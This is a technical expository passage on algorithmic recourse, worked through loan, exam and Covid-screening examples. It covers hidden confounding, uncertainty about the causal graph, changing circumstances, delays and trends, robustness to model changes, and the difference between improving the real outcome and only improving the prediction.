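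Suppose 20 per cent of people on low salaries have high savings, compared with 80 per cent of people on high salaries. A refused applicant has a low salary and low savings, and needs high savings for approval. People fall into four types: those who would have high savings on either salary, on neither, only on a high salary, or only on a low salary. If salary and savings have no hidden common cause, each type makes up the same share of people at both salary levels. At most 20 per cent of people can have high savings whatever their salary, so between 60 and 80 per cent must have high savings only on a high salary. The applicant is among the 80 per cent who would have low savings on a low salary, so the chance that a high salary would bring them high savings is between 60/80 = 75 per cent and 80/80 = 100 per cent.

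If there is a hidden common cause, the mix of types may differ between the salary groups. For example, everyone who would save well on a high salary may already have one. The bounds for our applicant then widen to 0 and 100 per cent, and the bank can't promise anything about the effect of a raise.

For larger problems, a computer searches over all the mixtures of types that reproduce the observed data and finds those with the lowest and highest expected prediction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend the action that takes the least effort among those whose lower bound is above one half, which guarantees success on average but not for each person. If experts know that only some pairs of features share hidden causes, the bounds become tighter but the search becomes harder. In early experiments, some actions had lower bounds above one half despite hidden causes.

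The number of types limits the method to a few features with few values. A yes-or-no feature with three yes-or-no causes has 2⁸ = 256 types, and a three-level feature with two three-level causes has 3⁹ = 19,683.

### Advice that works under every candidate graph

The methods so far need the right causal graph, but a Markov equivalence class contains several graphs. Avasarala and colleagues assume a known causal model and leave uncertainty about the graph to future work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) addresses this uncertainty.

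In the mortgage example, a bank can't tell from its data whether savings reduce an applicant's debt or debt prevents the applicant from saving. Each possibility has its own lowest-cost action, which fails if the other possibility is true. Setting both savings and debt has a slightly higher cost, 7, but works under both causal graphs, because the direction of the arrow between the two variables then no longer affects either value.

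The loan applicant is in a similar position if the bank doesn't know whether salary affects savings or savings affect salary. The scores below are calculated with the reversed coefficient of 3.12, and approval requires a score of 225,000.

| Action | If salary affects savings | If savings affect salary |
|---|---|---|
| Salary to 85,000 | 225,000 | 210,000 |
| Savings to 28,080 | 215,400 | 225,000 |
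| Salary to 100,000 | 262,500 | 225,000 |
| Savings to 30,000 | 225,000 | 240,600 |

The first two rows are the smallest changes that work under one graph, and both fail under the other. The last two work under both. Here the applicant doesn't have to fix both features, because the uncertain side effect can only help. On the cost measure from the previous section, saving 5,000 more takes about twice the effort of a 10,000 raise, and a 25,000 raise takes two and a half times the effort of a 10,000 raise. The bank should therefore recommend saving 5,000 more, although the applicant has to make the extra effort only because nobody knows the direction of the arrow.

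Li and colleagues turn this into a search problem. They fit Gaussian processes to the same records once for each candidate graph G. For an action a, the margin Δ(a; G) is the average prediction under that graph minus the raised threshold, with γ = 2. The task is then to

minimise cost(a) subject to Δ(a; G) ≥ 0 for every G.

The search adjusts the action in small steps, giving most weight to the graph under which the action does worst. It checks every action with new random draws under each graph and, of those that pass, keeps the one that requires the least effort.

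Sometimes no such action exists. Suppose a bank looked only at savings and our applicant could change only their salary. If savings affect salary and not the reverse, no pay rise would help, so no action could work under both graphs. The number of people with a workable action can also fall gradually as the number of graphs grows. In a constructed example with 20 possible graphs, Li and colleagues found an action for all 100 people when it had to work under 15 of the graphs, for 38 people when it had to work under 18, and for nobody when it had to work under all 20. They chose the prediction model and the order of the graphs to produce this effect, so the example doesn't show how often it happens.

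### Requiring success under most of the graphs

Li and colleagues therefore also allow a weaker requirement. Each graph gets a weight πG, and the weights add up to 1. An action passes if

Σ πG·[Δ(a; G) ≥ 0] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the square brackets mean 1 for true and 0 for false, as before, and ε is the share of the weight on which the action may fail. With equal weights and ε = 0.2, the action has to work under 80 per cent of the graphs.

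The formula counts successes rather than averaging the predictions, because there can be many refusals even when the average is high. In a test with three features and known equations, requiring a good average prediction gave 99 per cent of people a recommendation, but only 4 per cent of the recommended actions worked. Requiring success in 80 per cent of the graphs gave 94 per cent of people a recommendation, and 84 per cent of those actions worked.

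Their largest test had 20 features connected in a chain, with 20 possible graphs. They generated ten datasets, used 128 records from each to fit the equations, and looked for actions for 1,000 refused people. They also ran the search with a single graph picked at random for each person, which is roughly what a bank does if it chooses one graph without good reason.

| Requirement | Offered an action | Action works | Action fails |
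|---|---|---|---|
| Success under one random graph | 433 | 181 | 252 |
| Success under 80% of the graphs | 436 | 184 | 252 |
| Success under every graph | 341 | 251 | 90 |

Relaxing the requirement raised the number of people with a recommendation from 341 to 436, but the number whose action worked fell from 251 to 184. The relaxed version did no better than picking a graph at random. With 20 equally weighted graphs, an action can be recommended even if it fails under four of them, and the true graph may be one of the four. The search favours easier actions, which are often easier because they fail under some graphs. The actions for all 436 people passed a check with new draws from the fitted models, so such a check does not detect this problem.

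For the 341 people with a recommendation from both versions, meeting the stricter requirement also took about 30 per cent more effort. The recommended action would still have failed for 90 of them, although the true graph was one of the 20. These failures came from errors in the equations. When Li and colleagues ran similar tests with the correct equations for each graph, every action that passed under all the graphs worked. The results varied greatly between the ten datasets, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction of the differences.

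Requiring an action to succeed under only some of the possible graphs can also help. Li and colleagues ran a second test on simulated loan data with the same seven features as Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues. In one version they allowed eight graphs, which differed in the direction of three arrows, including the one between income and savings. When people could act on savings directly, 922 of 1,000 received an action that passed under every graph, and it worked for 921 of them. When they could not, only 19 received such an action, and it worked for 17. When the action had to pass under only half the graphs, 202 received one, and it worked for 186.

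Income affects savings in exactly half of the eight graphs, including the true one, which probably explains the improvement. People who can't act on savings directly mostly rely on higher income to increase their savings. With a requirement of 60 per cent, or five graphs, the number of people with an action fell back to 31. So relaxing the requirement helped because the share happened to be low enough to leave out the wrong graphs, and a bank wouldn't know in advance which share would do that.

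The weights matter as much as the required share. In another test with 20 features and 500 people, Li and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the graphs, each with a required share of 80 per cent. Equal weights gave 205 people an action, which worked for 162 of them. Putting most of the weight on the true graph gave 236 people an action, which worked for all of them. Putting most of it on a wrong graph, chosen because it made actions look more effective than they were, gave 258 people an action, which worked for only 38 of them.

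All of these tests use simulated data, because checking whether an action works requires knowing the true equations. Li and colleagues also assume that the bank already has the correct equivalence class and that there are no hidden common causes. The number of graphs in a class can grow exponentially with the number of undecided arrows, and the method must fit and check every one. With 20 graphs, the search took about four seconds per person on a laptop-class processor.

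### Choosing what to recommend

A bank can calculate the best action with a doubtful arrow pointing each way. If the advice is the same, the arrow's direction doesn't matter for that applicant. If the advice differs, an action that sets all the affected features, or whose uncertain side effects can only help, is worth some extra effort. Expert knowledge is most useful for the few arrows whose direction still matters, and an experiment may be worth running if one of them affects many applicants.

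The bank should also allow a margin for errors in the equations, since advice that only just reached the threshold according to a fitted line failed most often in the tests. It should judge a method by comparing how many of the recommended actions are likely to work with how many are likely to fail, rather than by how many people receive a recommendation, because an applicant may waste a year of effort on one that fails.

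If no action works under every graph, Li and colleagues advise telling people what share of the graphs, by weight, the recommended action works under and which graphs it fails under. Few applicants would know how to use a graph, but the bank can translate it into plain advice. It could tell our applicant that a salary of 85,000 is enough if their savings also reach 28,000, and that if their savings stay at 25,000 after the raise, they will need to save another 3,000 before applying. This advice is correct whichever way the arrow points, as long as the bank keeps the same rule.

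## When circumstances or the model change before the person applies again

The advice to earn 85,000 dollars assumes that the refused applicant will still have 2,500 more in savings than is usual for their salary. But a rent rise or a new baby could end the extra saving before they apply again. If they had only the usual savings for that salary, 25,500, their score would be 212,500. That is 12,500 too low, so the bank would refuse them again even though they had followed its advice.

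### Fixed and redrawn noise

Abduction, action and prediction keep all of a person's noise the same. Plečko and colleagues treat this as a special case. They split the noise into a fixed part, such as ability or thrift, and a circumstantial part that can change after the person acts. Their model therefore adds P(u* | u), the distribution of the new noise u* given the old noise u, to an ordinary structural causal model. An action is acceptable if the favourable prediction is likely enough under the new noise, given the person's observed features.

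Their example is a student who fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The score is

T = X + 2·ability − stress + sleep,

where X is 1 for students who attend office hours and 0 for the others. The pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a standard normal distribution. Ability stays the same for the retake, while stress and sleep take new values.

Suppose a student who skipped office hours has an ability of 1, stress of 1 and sleep of −1. The score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, a fail. If the student attends office hours before the retake, the new score is 1 + 2 − stress + sleep, which has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. The chance of passing is about 92 per cent. Plečko and colleagues give 76 per cent because their calculation drops the factor of 2 on ability. Under their equations, 76 per cent is the student's chance of passing the retake without office hours.

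The university knows only that the student scored 0 without office hours, not the student's ability, stress or sleep. The student could be able and have had a bad week, or be average and have had an average week. The total noise has a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, of which ability contributes 4, so on average two thirds of a student's old noise carries over to the retake. Given a score of 0, the new noise has mean 0 and variance 6 − 4²/6 = 10/3. With office hours the new score is centred on 1, the pass mark, so the chance of passing is 1/2.

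So someone who knew the student's full noise could promise a 92 per cent chance of passing after office hours, but an adviser who has only the score can promise 50 per cent. By the same calculation, a student with this score has a 29 per cent chance of passing a second attempt without office hours. The advice therefore raises the chance of passing by about 21 percentage points, and counting everyone who passes the retake would overstate its effect.

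### When ordinary records are enough

A bank's ordinary records contain each person once, so they can't reveal how noise changes over time. Plečko and colleagues state an assumption under which such records are still useful, which they call post-recourse stability:

- For variables that the action doesn't affect, the noise stays exactly the same.
- For variables that it does affect, the fixed part of the noise stays the same, and the circumstantial part comes from the same distribution as before.

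They prove that, under this assumption, people who reach a salary of 85,000 by acting on advice have the same spread of savings as people who already earn 85,000. The bank can then read that spread from its records.

The second condition fails if acting systematically changes people's circumstances. Students may do better on a retake because of practice, or worse because of anxiety. If stress before the retake averages 1 instead of 0 and sleep averages −1, the chance of passing for the student who scored 0 falls from 50 to 14 per cent, even with office hours. A better-paid job in a city with higher rents would have a similar effect on savings. The first condition is also a strong assumption when the action takes years, because the applicant's debts, for example, will probably change.

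### Coupling a person's rank before and after

Stability determines the spread of savings at the new salary but not where the applicant falls within it. Plečko and colleagues estimate this using ranks. A person's rank for a variable is the share of people with the same values of its direct causes who have a lower value of the variable. The applicant's savings are one standard deviation above the average for a salary of 75,000, so their rank is 84 per cent.

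A copula is a function that couples two ranks. It gives the probability that the old rank is below u and the new rank is below v. Plečko and colleagues choose Frank's copula,

C(u, v) = −(1/θ)·log[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)],

where θ sets the strength of the coupling. They express this strength as Kendall's τ, which is easier to interpret. If we pick two people at random, τ is the probability that they keep their order minus the probability that they swap. At τ = 1 everyone keeps their rank. At τ = 0 the old rank contains no information about the new one. At τ = 0.5 three pairs in four keep their order.

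The method then works as follows:

1. Use the ordinary records to estimate how each affected feature varies among people with the same direct causes.
2. Find the person's rank for each of these features.
3. Draw many new ranks from the copula, given the old rank.
4. Turn each new rank into a value, using the spread at the new values of the causes. Go through the features in causal order.
5. Run the prediction model on each set of values and count the favourable results.

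For the loan applicant, this gives the following chances of approval.

| τ | Salary of 85,000 | Salary of 90,000 | Salary needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 85,000 |
| 0.8 | 49% | over 99% | 87,100 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 88% | 90,500 |
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 96,400 |

The chance of approval at a salary of 85,000 dollars drops from certainty to less than half as soon as τ falls below 1. That salary brings the applicant exactly to the threshold, so any decline in their saving rank leads to a refusal. At τ = 0.8, another 2,100 dollars of salary raises the chance to 90 per cent.

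Ordinary records cannot determine τ, however many the bank has. The bank can repeat the calculation with several values of τ to see how much the advice changes. In this example the right salary varies by 11,400 dollars, more than the raise in the original advice, so it would be worth finding out the true value of τ.

### Data on the same people before and after acting

A bank that has started giving advice can record what happens to the people who follow it. Plečko and colleagues call such records recourse data. The bank can calculate two ranks from each person's features before and after acting, then choose the τ that makes the observed pairs of ranks most likely.

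Only refused people act on advice, and they tend to have low ranks, so the data are skewed. The estimate avoids this problem by using the probability of each new rank given the old one. It is harder to allow for differences between refused people who follow the advice and those who don't. If whether people follow it depends only on recorded features, the bank can give more weight to those who followed it although people like them rarely do. If it depends on something unrecorded, such as determination, the method doesn't apply. This is a serious limitation, since determined people are probably also better at saving.

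The same data can test the copula. The method compares the observed pairs of ranks with pairs simulated from the fitted copula, and rejects the copula if the difference is larger than chance would explain. A rejection can mean that another copula would fit better or that stability doesn't hold.

In that case, Plečko and colleagues drop both assumptions and predict a feature's new value directly from its old value and from the old and new values of its causes. This requires many more before-and-after records. They prove that in linear models, including the old noise makes predictions more accurate once the sample is large enough. If the old and new noise have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the prediction error falls by a fraction ρ². With the exam's correlation of 2/3, it falls by 44 per cent.

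### Tests on home credit applicants

Plečko and colleagues tried the copula method on data from 10,459 people who had applied for a home equity line of credit. They trained a random forest to predict credit risk, kept the ten most important features and assumed a causal graph over them. They picked refused applicants who had been late on more than 30 per cent of their credit accounts and were using over half of their credit limit. The action was to raise the share of accounts without late payments to 85 per cent and cut credit use to 20 per cent of the limit.

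They simulated 100 results per person for values of τ between 0.7 and 1. As expected, the predictions varied more as τ fell. This shows how to do a sensitivity analysis but doesn't test the method's accuracy, because the data don't include anyone's features after acting. The action is also less feasible than it looks, because nobody can undo a late payment. An applicant with nine accounts, three of them once overdue, would need eleven new accounts with a clean record to raise the share never overdue to 85 per cent.

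To test the parts that need recourse data, they generated artificial applicants from equations fitted to the real records. In version A, Frank's copula with τ = 2/3 linked the old and new ranks. In version B, everyone's rank rose after acting, which breaks the stability condition. They ran the copula test 100 times on each version, using 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after records each time. The test rejected the copula at about the rate expected by chance in version A and usually rejected it in version B, so a few hundred before-and-after pairs can be enough to detect a violation this large.

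For version B, they also compared three ways of predicting what would happen to 50 new people. The regression that included the old values came closest to the true distribution of predictions, followed by a regression on the new causes alone. The copula, whose assumptions were false here, came last.

### Actions that take time to work

Even if nothing else changes, an action's effects take time. If our applicant reapplied on the first day of the new job, their savings would still be 25,000 and their score would be 210,000. The causal model includes the raise's final effect on savings but not the months that savings take to grow.

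Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that ignoring these delays biases recommendations towards causes at the start of the graph. In their example, college education improves skill, and skill raises salary. Someone who wants a higher salary could go to college or take a training course. If college has a large enough effect on skill, the usual search recommends college, even though the course would bring results years earlier.

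They propose giving each arrow a response time and adding the delay to the cost:

cost = size of the change + λ × delay,

where λ sets how much waiting matters. The delay can be the time along the slowest causal path. It can also be an average over the paths, weighted by how much of the effect each one carries. Suppose savings take a year to respond to a raise. The direct path from salary to the loan score carries 1 of the total effect of 2.5 and works immediately, while the path through savings carries 1.5 and takes a year. The slowest path takes one year and the average delay is 0.6 years. The average is less sensitive to a slow path that hardly matters, but our applicant needs the whole effect and so has to wait the full year. Beretta and Cinquini also suggest using the delay as a limit, for someone who must buy a house within two months, say.

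To check for the bias, Beretta and Cinquini generated 10,000 loan applicants from equations they wrote themselves and raised each feature by an amount that took equal effort. Raising education improved the outcome by 0.181 per unit of effort, compared with 0.137 for income. A search that ignores delays would therefore recommend more education. The result depends on those equations and on the choice to measure each change against the feature's own noise rather than its total variation. They used the noise because later variables inherit variation from their causes, so measuring against total variation would make changes to them look easy.

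### Trends that invalidate advice

The population can change while the applicant works towards a better salary. Suppose rising rents cut everyone's savings by 500 dollars a year. If the applicant reaches 85,000 after three years, their savings will be 26,500 instead of 28,000 and their score will be 217,500. They would need a salary of 88,000, and each further year would raise that by another 1,000.

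De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem with causal models in which each variable can depend on the past. They assume that the prediction model stays the same and that an action takes full effect at a known later date. Their main results are:

- Abduction can reveal a person's past noise but not their future noise. The best action for one person is therefore impossible to know in advance, unless the noise never varies.
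- Advice based on the average for similar people stays optimal if the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and its variation don't change over time. With a trend, the best action can depend on the date.
- A fixed safety margin doesn't solve the problem. For any margin, there is some trend and some delay that defeats it.

The loan example illustrates the last result. With rents rising, an income of 87,000 would be enough for approval for two years, but not in the third. Recalculating the advice when the applicant returns isn't enough either, because the new advice also takes time to follow and rents keep rising in the meantime.

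De Toni and colleagues therefore replace the fixed margin with a forecast. Their method, T-SAR, simulates many versions of the person's features at the future date. It finds the version for which the current action works worst, adjusts the action to help in that case, and repeats until the action works for all of them. The user has to supply the forecasting model and the date.

They added artificial trends to three datasets and tested it on them. All the methods used equations estimated from the first 50 time steps. On the loan data, the share of recommended actions that worked changed over time as follows.

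| Time step | T-SAR | Best method without a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 92% |
| 60 | 89% | 65% |
| 70 | 84% | 66% |
| 100 | 72% | 39% |

Using the forecast gave worse results at the start and much better results later, although the results at step 100 varied widely between the ten runs. In this dataset, income had a trend but savings did not. T-SAR recommended interventions on income, while the other methods did not.

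The forecast didn't help on the other two datasets at step 100. On census data about income, T-SAR succeeded for 96 per cent of people and the best other method for 97. On criminal justice records, T-SAR succeeded for 78 per cent and the best other method for 87, because the forecasting model underestimated the trend. With a perfect forecast, T-SAR did best there too. A bank's forecasts of savings and incomes over several years will be far from perfect. De Toni and colleagues also point out that banks don't share their data on people who reapply, so nobody outside the banks has been able to test these methods on real applicants.

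### Imprecise actions and errors in the records

People rarely hit a target exactly. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the example of someone who needs a raise of 500 dollars and gets 505, or 499.95. They define the invalidation rate as the probability that the action fails because of such differences. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every feature, and f is the model's score above the threshold, the rate is approximately

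1 − Φ(f/(σ·‖∇f‖)),

where ‖∇f‖ measures how steeply the score changes with the features. Advice that lands exactly on the threshold has f = 0, so it fails half the time however small the errors are.

Suppose our applicant's actual salary varies around the salary they aim for, with a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars. They need to aim for about 87,600 dollars to keep the risk of failure to 10 per cent, 88,300 for 5 per cent, and 89,700 for 1 per cent. Each percentage point of risk removed requires a larger increase in salary than the last. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove this trade-off for linear models. Their method, PROBE, lets the person choose an acceptable risk, then searches for an easy action that keeps the risk within that limit.

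They compared it with methods that guard against the worst case. One of these is ROAR, which *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* introduced to handle changes in the prediction model. The table gives results for a logistic regression on 150,000 credit records. A cost of 1 means moving one feature across its whole range, and the errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of that range.

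| Method | Actions that fail | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ustun and colleagues, no margin | 47% | 0.29 |
| Wachter and colleagues, no margin | 45% | 0.49 |
| PROBE, maximum risk set at 35% | 24% | 0.60 |
| Worst case for recorded features | 35% | 1.27 |
| ROAR | 0% | 1.74 |

ROAR removes the risk at six times the cost of the lowest-cost advice. It did much worse with neural networks, where its average cost on census data was 19.8, although a person has only 14 attributes to change. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) also reports that the average ROAR action for a neural network could be longer than the distance between the two most different people in the data.

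*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) presents the method in the fourth row, which deals with errors in the features that the bank has on record, or small changes in them while the person acts. The paper proves that, under mild conditions such as additive noise, the action that takes the least effort always fails for some person arbitrarily similar to the applicant. In its tests, changes of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate such actions. For age in the census data, this is about 50 days to 7 minutes.

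If the prediction model and the causal relationships are linear, the bank can raise the threshold by the largest fall in the score that the errors could cause, then calculate ordinary advice. Suppose the applicant's recorded salary and savings could each be 500 dollars too high. An error in salary changes the score by 2.5 points per dollar, and an error in savings changes it by 5. The threshold therefore rises by 7.5 × 500 = 3,750 points, and the advised raise grows from 10,000 to 11,500 dollars. If the bank names a target salary instead of a raise, the error in recorded salary no longer matters, and a salary of 86,000 dollars is enough.

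This safety requires the applicant to do more. The bank could instead approve anyone who followed its advice, whatever happened in the meantime, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that this could harm both sides. If the applicant's working hours have fallen and they can no longer afford the loan, the bank loses money and the applicant may go bankrupt.

One proposal moves part of the burden of guarding against errors to the bank, which trains its prediction model differently. The training penalises reliance on features that people can't change and encourages the model to behave almost linearly near the data. In experiments, more people then had an action that would still work despite errors, usually at a similar or lower cost. Accuracy didn't fall on three of the five datasets, and it fell by at most 3 per cent on the other two.

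### When the bank replaces its model

Banks refit their models as the economy changes and new records arrive. They may also refit them because many applicants have followed the advice, which the next section covers. An applicant can therefore follow all the advice and then be assessed under a different rule.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* set out the standard way of guarding against this in 2021. Its method, ROAR, imagines that an adversary can change the model's weights by a limited amount, and chooses the feature values x that do best against the worst change:

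minimise over x the maximum over θ′ of loss(x; θ′) + λ·cost(x),

where θ′ ranges over all models within a distance α of the current one, and the loss is large when the model θ′ would refuse x. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, call the whole expression the price of recourse. This version of the problem ignores causal effects between features, but we can include them in the loan example.

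If the bank's weights on salary and savings could both fall by 0.05, our applicant would need a salary of about 87,300 instead of 85,000. If the two weights could fall by only 0.05 in total, the worst case would be a 0.05 drop in the salary weight alone, because salary is the larger number, and a salary of about 86,700 would be enough. So the extra salary needed for robustness depends on which changes the bank thinks possible.

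A step-by-step search like ROAR's can settle on an action that is harder than necessary, because the problem is not convex even for linear models. Kayastha and colleagues, in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), gave the first algorithm that provably finds the best answer for linear models when every weight can change by up to α. Kyaw and colleagues did the same for a limit on the total change across all weights. Under that limit, the worst change always affects a single weight, so with d features the algorithm can solve 2d easy problems, one for each weight moving up or down, and keep the best answer.

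The table gives the average price for logistic regression on the German credit records and on 1,159 loans to small businesses in California, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

| Possible change in the model | Method | German credit | Small business loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change up to α | Optimal | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Total change up to α | ROAR | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Every weight up to α | Optimal | 1.12 | 0.53 |
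| Every weight up to α | ROAR | 1.54 | 2.10 |

Much of ROAR's high price therefore comes from its search, not from robustness itself. The comparison between the two limits is less informative, because a limit on the total change rules out many models that the other limit allows, so it necessarily gives a lower price. Kyaw and colleagues state their theorem for a whole family of limits, including the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights. But their proof relies on the worst change falling on one weight, and under the Euclidean limit, spreading the change over several weights can lower the score further.

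Published costs for ROAR also need some caution. *RecourseBench* repeated ROAR's experiments, and 36 of its 72 measurements came within 15 per cent of the original values. The share of actions that worked matched closely, but the costs often didn't.

A worst case over all nearby models is also pessimistic, because most of those models would predict poorly and no bank would adopt them. *ElliCE* (2026) considers only models about as accurate as the current one, and finds actions that work for every model in an approximation of that set. Salary and savings rise together, so a refitted model that gives less weight to one will often give more to the other. If the weight on salary fell from 1 to 0.9 and the weight on savings rose from 5 to 5.33, our applicant would score about 225,800 with a salary of 85,000 and still get the loan. If only the weight on salary fell, they would score 216,500 and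 be refused.

Because the bank decides when and how to refit its model, it also has information that is ignored if model changes are treated as the choices of an outside adversary. Kayastha and colleagues found that even an unreliable prediction of the future model can reduce how much applicants must change to follow robust advice. They don't explain how to make one, but a bank that already has a new model in testing could check its advice against both versions before sending it.

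## Whether the action improves the real outcome or only the prediction

Either a raise of 10,000 dollars or another 5,000 in savings would bring the refused applicant's score, Ŷ, up to the bank's threshold. But the score is only a prediction of the outcome, Y, and an action that raises the score may not make the applicant more likely to repay.

Suppose that repayment depends on salary and thrift, and that the savings balance itself makes no difference. On the same scale as the score, the applicant's real ability to repay is

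Y = 2.5·X1 + 5·U2,

where X1 is salary and U2, the noise in savings, here stands for thrift alone. The bank can't measure thrift, but savings reveal it, because X2 = 0.3·X1 + U2. Putting this into the bank's formula turns X1 + 5·X2 into 2.5·X1 + 5·U2. The score therefore matches Y exactly for everyone in the bank's records, although savings don't affect repayment.

Suppose the applicant borrows 5,000 dollars from a relative and deposits it in their account. Their score rises to 225,000 and the bank approves the loan, but Y is still 200,000. A raise to 85,000 would have brought both numbers to 225,000. Spending less would also have raised both, but the bank can't tell from the balance whether the extra 5,000 came from thrift or from a relative.

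König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, use "acceptance" for a favourable change in the prediction Ŷ and "improvement" for a favourable change in the real outcome Y. Acceptance without improvement is gaming. Many prediction models are easy to game because they use effects of Y as inputs. These effects are often excellent evidence of Y, but changing them doesn't change Y.

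In their example, a hospital wants to keep out infected visitors who have no recent test certificate. In the invented data, half of all visitors are vaccinated, and 91 per cent of vaccinated visitors are free of Covid, compared with 9 per cent of unvaccinated visitors. Symptoms appear in 95 per cent of infected people and 5 per cent of healthy ones. A logistic regression fitted to 2,000 such records admits everyone without symptoms and refuses everyone with them, regardless of vaccination status. Its accuracy is about 95 per cent.

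In the example, suppressing symptoms has a cost of 0.1 and getting vaccinated 0.5. A method that looks for the lowest-cost way to change Ŷ therefore recommends cough drops, even if it uses the correct causal model. Everyone who takes them gets in, and 95 per cent of these people have Covid.

### Predicting only from causes

Blöbaum and Shimizu note that the value c from their formula is best for Ŷ but generally not for Y. Their remedy is to give the prediction model only the direct causes of Y, so that an intervention on any feature changes the expected prediction and the expected outcome equally. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) makes the same point about prediction in general. The relationship between Y and its direct causes stays the same whichever features people change, if the model includes all of those causes. A model that uses symptoms of Y stays accurate only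 while nobody intervenes on them.

This remedy can make predictions less accurate. If the hospital used only vaccination status, it would be wrong 9 per cent of the time instead of 5. The bank would have to ignore savings and lend to anyone earning at least 90,000 dollars. If salaries are normally distributed, about 5 per cent of its decisions would then be wrong, compared with none before. The applicant would need a raise of 15,000 dollars instead of 10,000, because the bank could no longer see that they are thrifty.

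The bank also can't include every cause of Y in its model, because it can't measure thrift. If thrifty people tended to earn more, the weight on salary would contain part of the effect of thrift, and a raise would improve Y by less than the model predicts.

### Advice that aims at the real outcome

The alternative is to keep the accurate model and restrict the advice. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) proposed recommending only actions that improve both the prediction Ŷ and the real outcome Y, assuming that the features determine Y exactly. The 2022 version, improvement-focused causal recourse, works with probabilities and no longer requires Ŷ to improve. That requirement is redundant when improving Y leads to acceptance anyway, and otherwise it would exclude some real and possibly easier improvements from the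 recommendations because of the prediction model's limits.

Write p(a) for the probability that Y is favourable after action a. The task is to

minimise cost(a) subject to p(a) ≥ p*,

where the user chooses the required probability p*, for example 95 per cent. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the search never recommends acting on anything else. König and colleagues define p(a) in two ways, depending on what the adviser knows:

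- For one person, p(a) = P(Y′ = 1 | do(a), x), where Y′ is the outcome after the action and x stands for all the person's current features. This takes the full structural equations.
- For a subgroup, the probability depends only on those features in x that the action can't affect. This takes the causal graph and the absence of hidden common causes.

The calculation for one person is harder because a refused person's current Y is unknown. It therefore performs abduction once for each of the two possible values of Y and averages the results, weighting each by how likely that value is.

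In the hospital example, an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has a 99.5 per cent chance of having Covid. If they have it, their noise has its usual value, and in these simple equations vaccination would leave them free of Covid. For the other 0.5 per cent, the equations reverse the effect, so the visitor's chance of improvement through vaccination is 99.5 per cent. The subgroup calculation can't use symptoms, because vaccination affects them, so it gives the figure for all visitors, 91 per cent. If p* is 95 per cent, the calculation that uses symptoms recommends vaccination, but no action is good enough under the subgroup calculation. Neither calculation recommends cough drops, which leave the chance of being free of Covid at 0.5 per cent.

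### From improvement to acceptance

People who improve also want the new decision to go their way. Suppose the average score of the people who take an action equals their probability of improvement, p. Let t be the decision threshold and η the share whom the model accepts. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so p can't exceed η + (1 − η)·t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (p − t)/(1 − t).

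With a threshold of 0.5, a 95 per cent chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, and a 75 per cent chance guarantees at least 50 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance of improvement, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

For the subgroup version, the best possible ordinary model meets the condition on the average score because acting on causes doesn't change how the features relate to Y. This again requires no hidden common causes, and also that people's new features resemble some of the model's training data.

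The version for one person uses information that an ordinary model doesn't have. Suppose X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, and each step adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that X2 can't exceed 2. Someone with X1 = 0 and X2 = 2 must have gained 1 at both steps, so raising X1 to 1 would certainly bring Y to 2. But the new values, X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, are also possible with Y = 1. A model that uses only those values would give Y = 2 a probability of two thirds, because two of the three possible combinations of noise lead to it. (König and colleagues put the probability at one half.) König and colleagues therefore propose that the decision-maker keep the person's old features and the recommended action on file, and use them with the new features when the person reapplies.

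### Tests of improvement-focused advice

König and colleagues tested the method on four datasets generated from known equations, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The table compares causal recourse that aims to change the prediction, Ŷ, with recourse that aims to improve the real outcome, Y. Both methods use the full equations and require a 95 per cent chance of achieving their own aim. For the fifth column, the researchers fitted other models, with similar accuracy, to data of the original kind.

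| Data | Advice aims at | Y improves | Accepted | Accepted by other models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes of Y | Ŷ | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
| Three causes of Y | Y | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |
| Two causes, one effect | Ŷ | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.2 |
| Two causes, one effect | Y | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
| Programming skill | Ŷ | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Programming skill | Y | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
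| Covid screening | Ŷ | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Covid screening | Y | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

Every feature in the first dataset is a cause of Y, so gaming is impossible. Even so, only half of the people improved when the advice targeted Ŷ. That advice recommends only enough change to raise the predicted probability to the 50 per cent threshold, and about half of the people with that predicted probability have the favourable outcome.

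In the programming data, an employer predicts skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Advice aimed at changing the prediction Ŷ told applicants to polish their GitHub profiles, for example by adding contributions, which made none of them more skilled. Advice aimed at improving skill itself recommended a degree or more experience, at about a hundred times the cost. The researchers assigned these costs themselves, so the ratio shows only that real improvement can be far harder than gaming the prediction.

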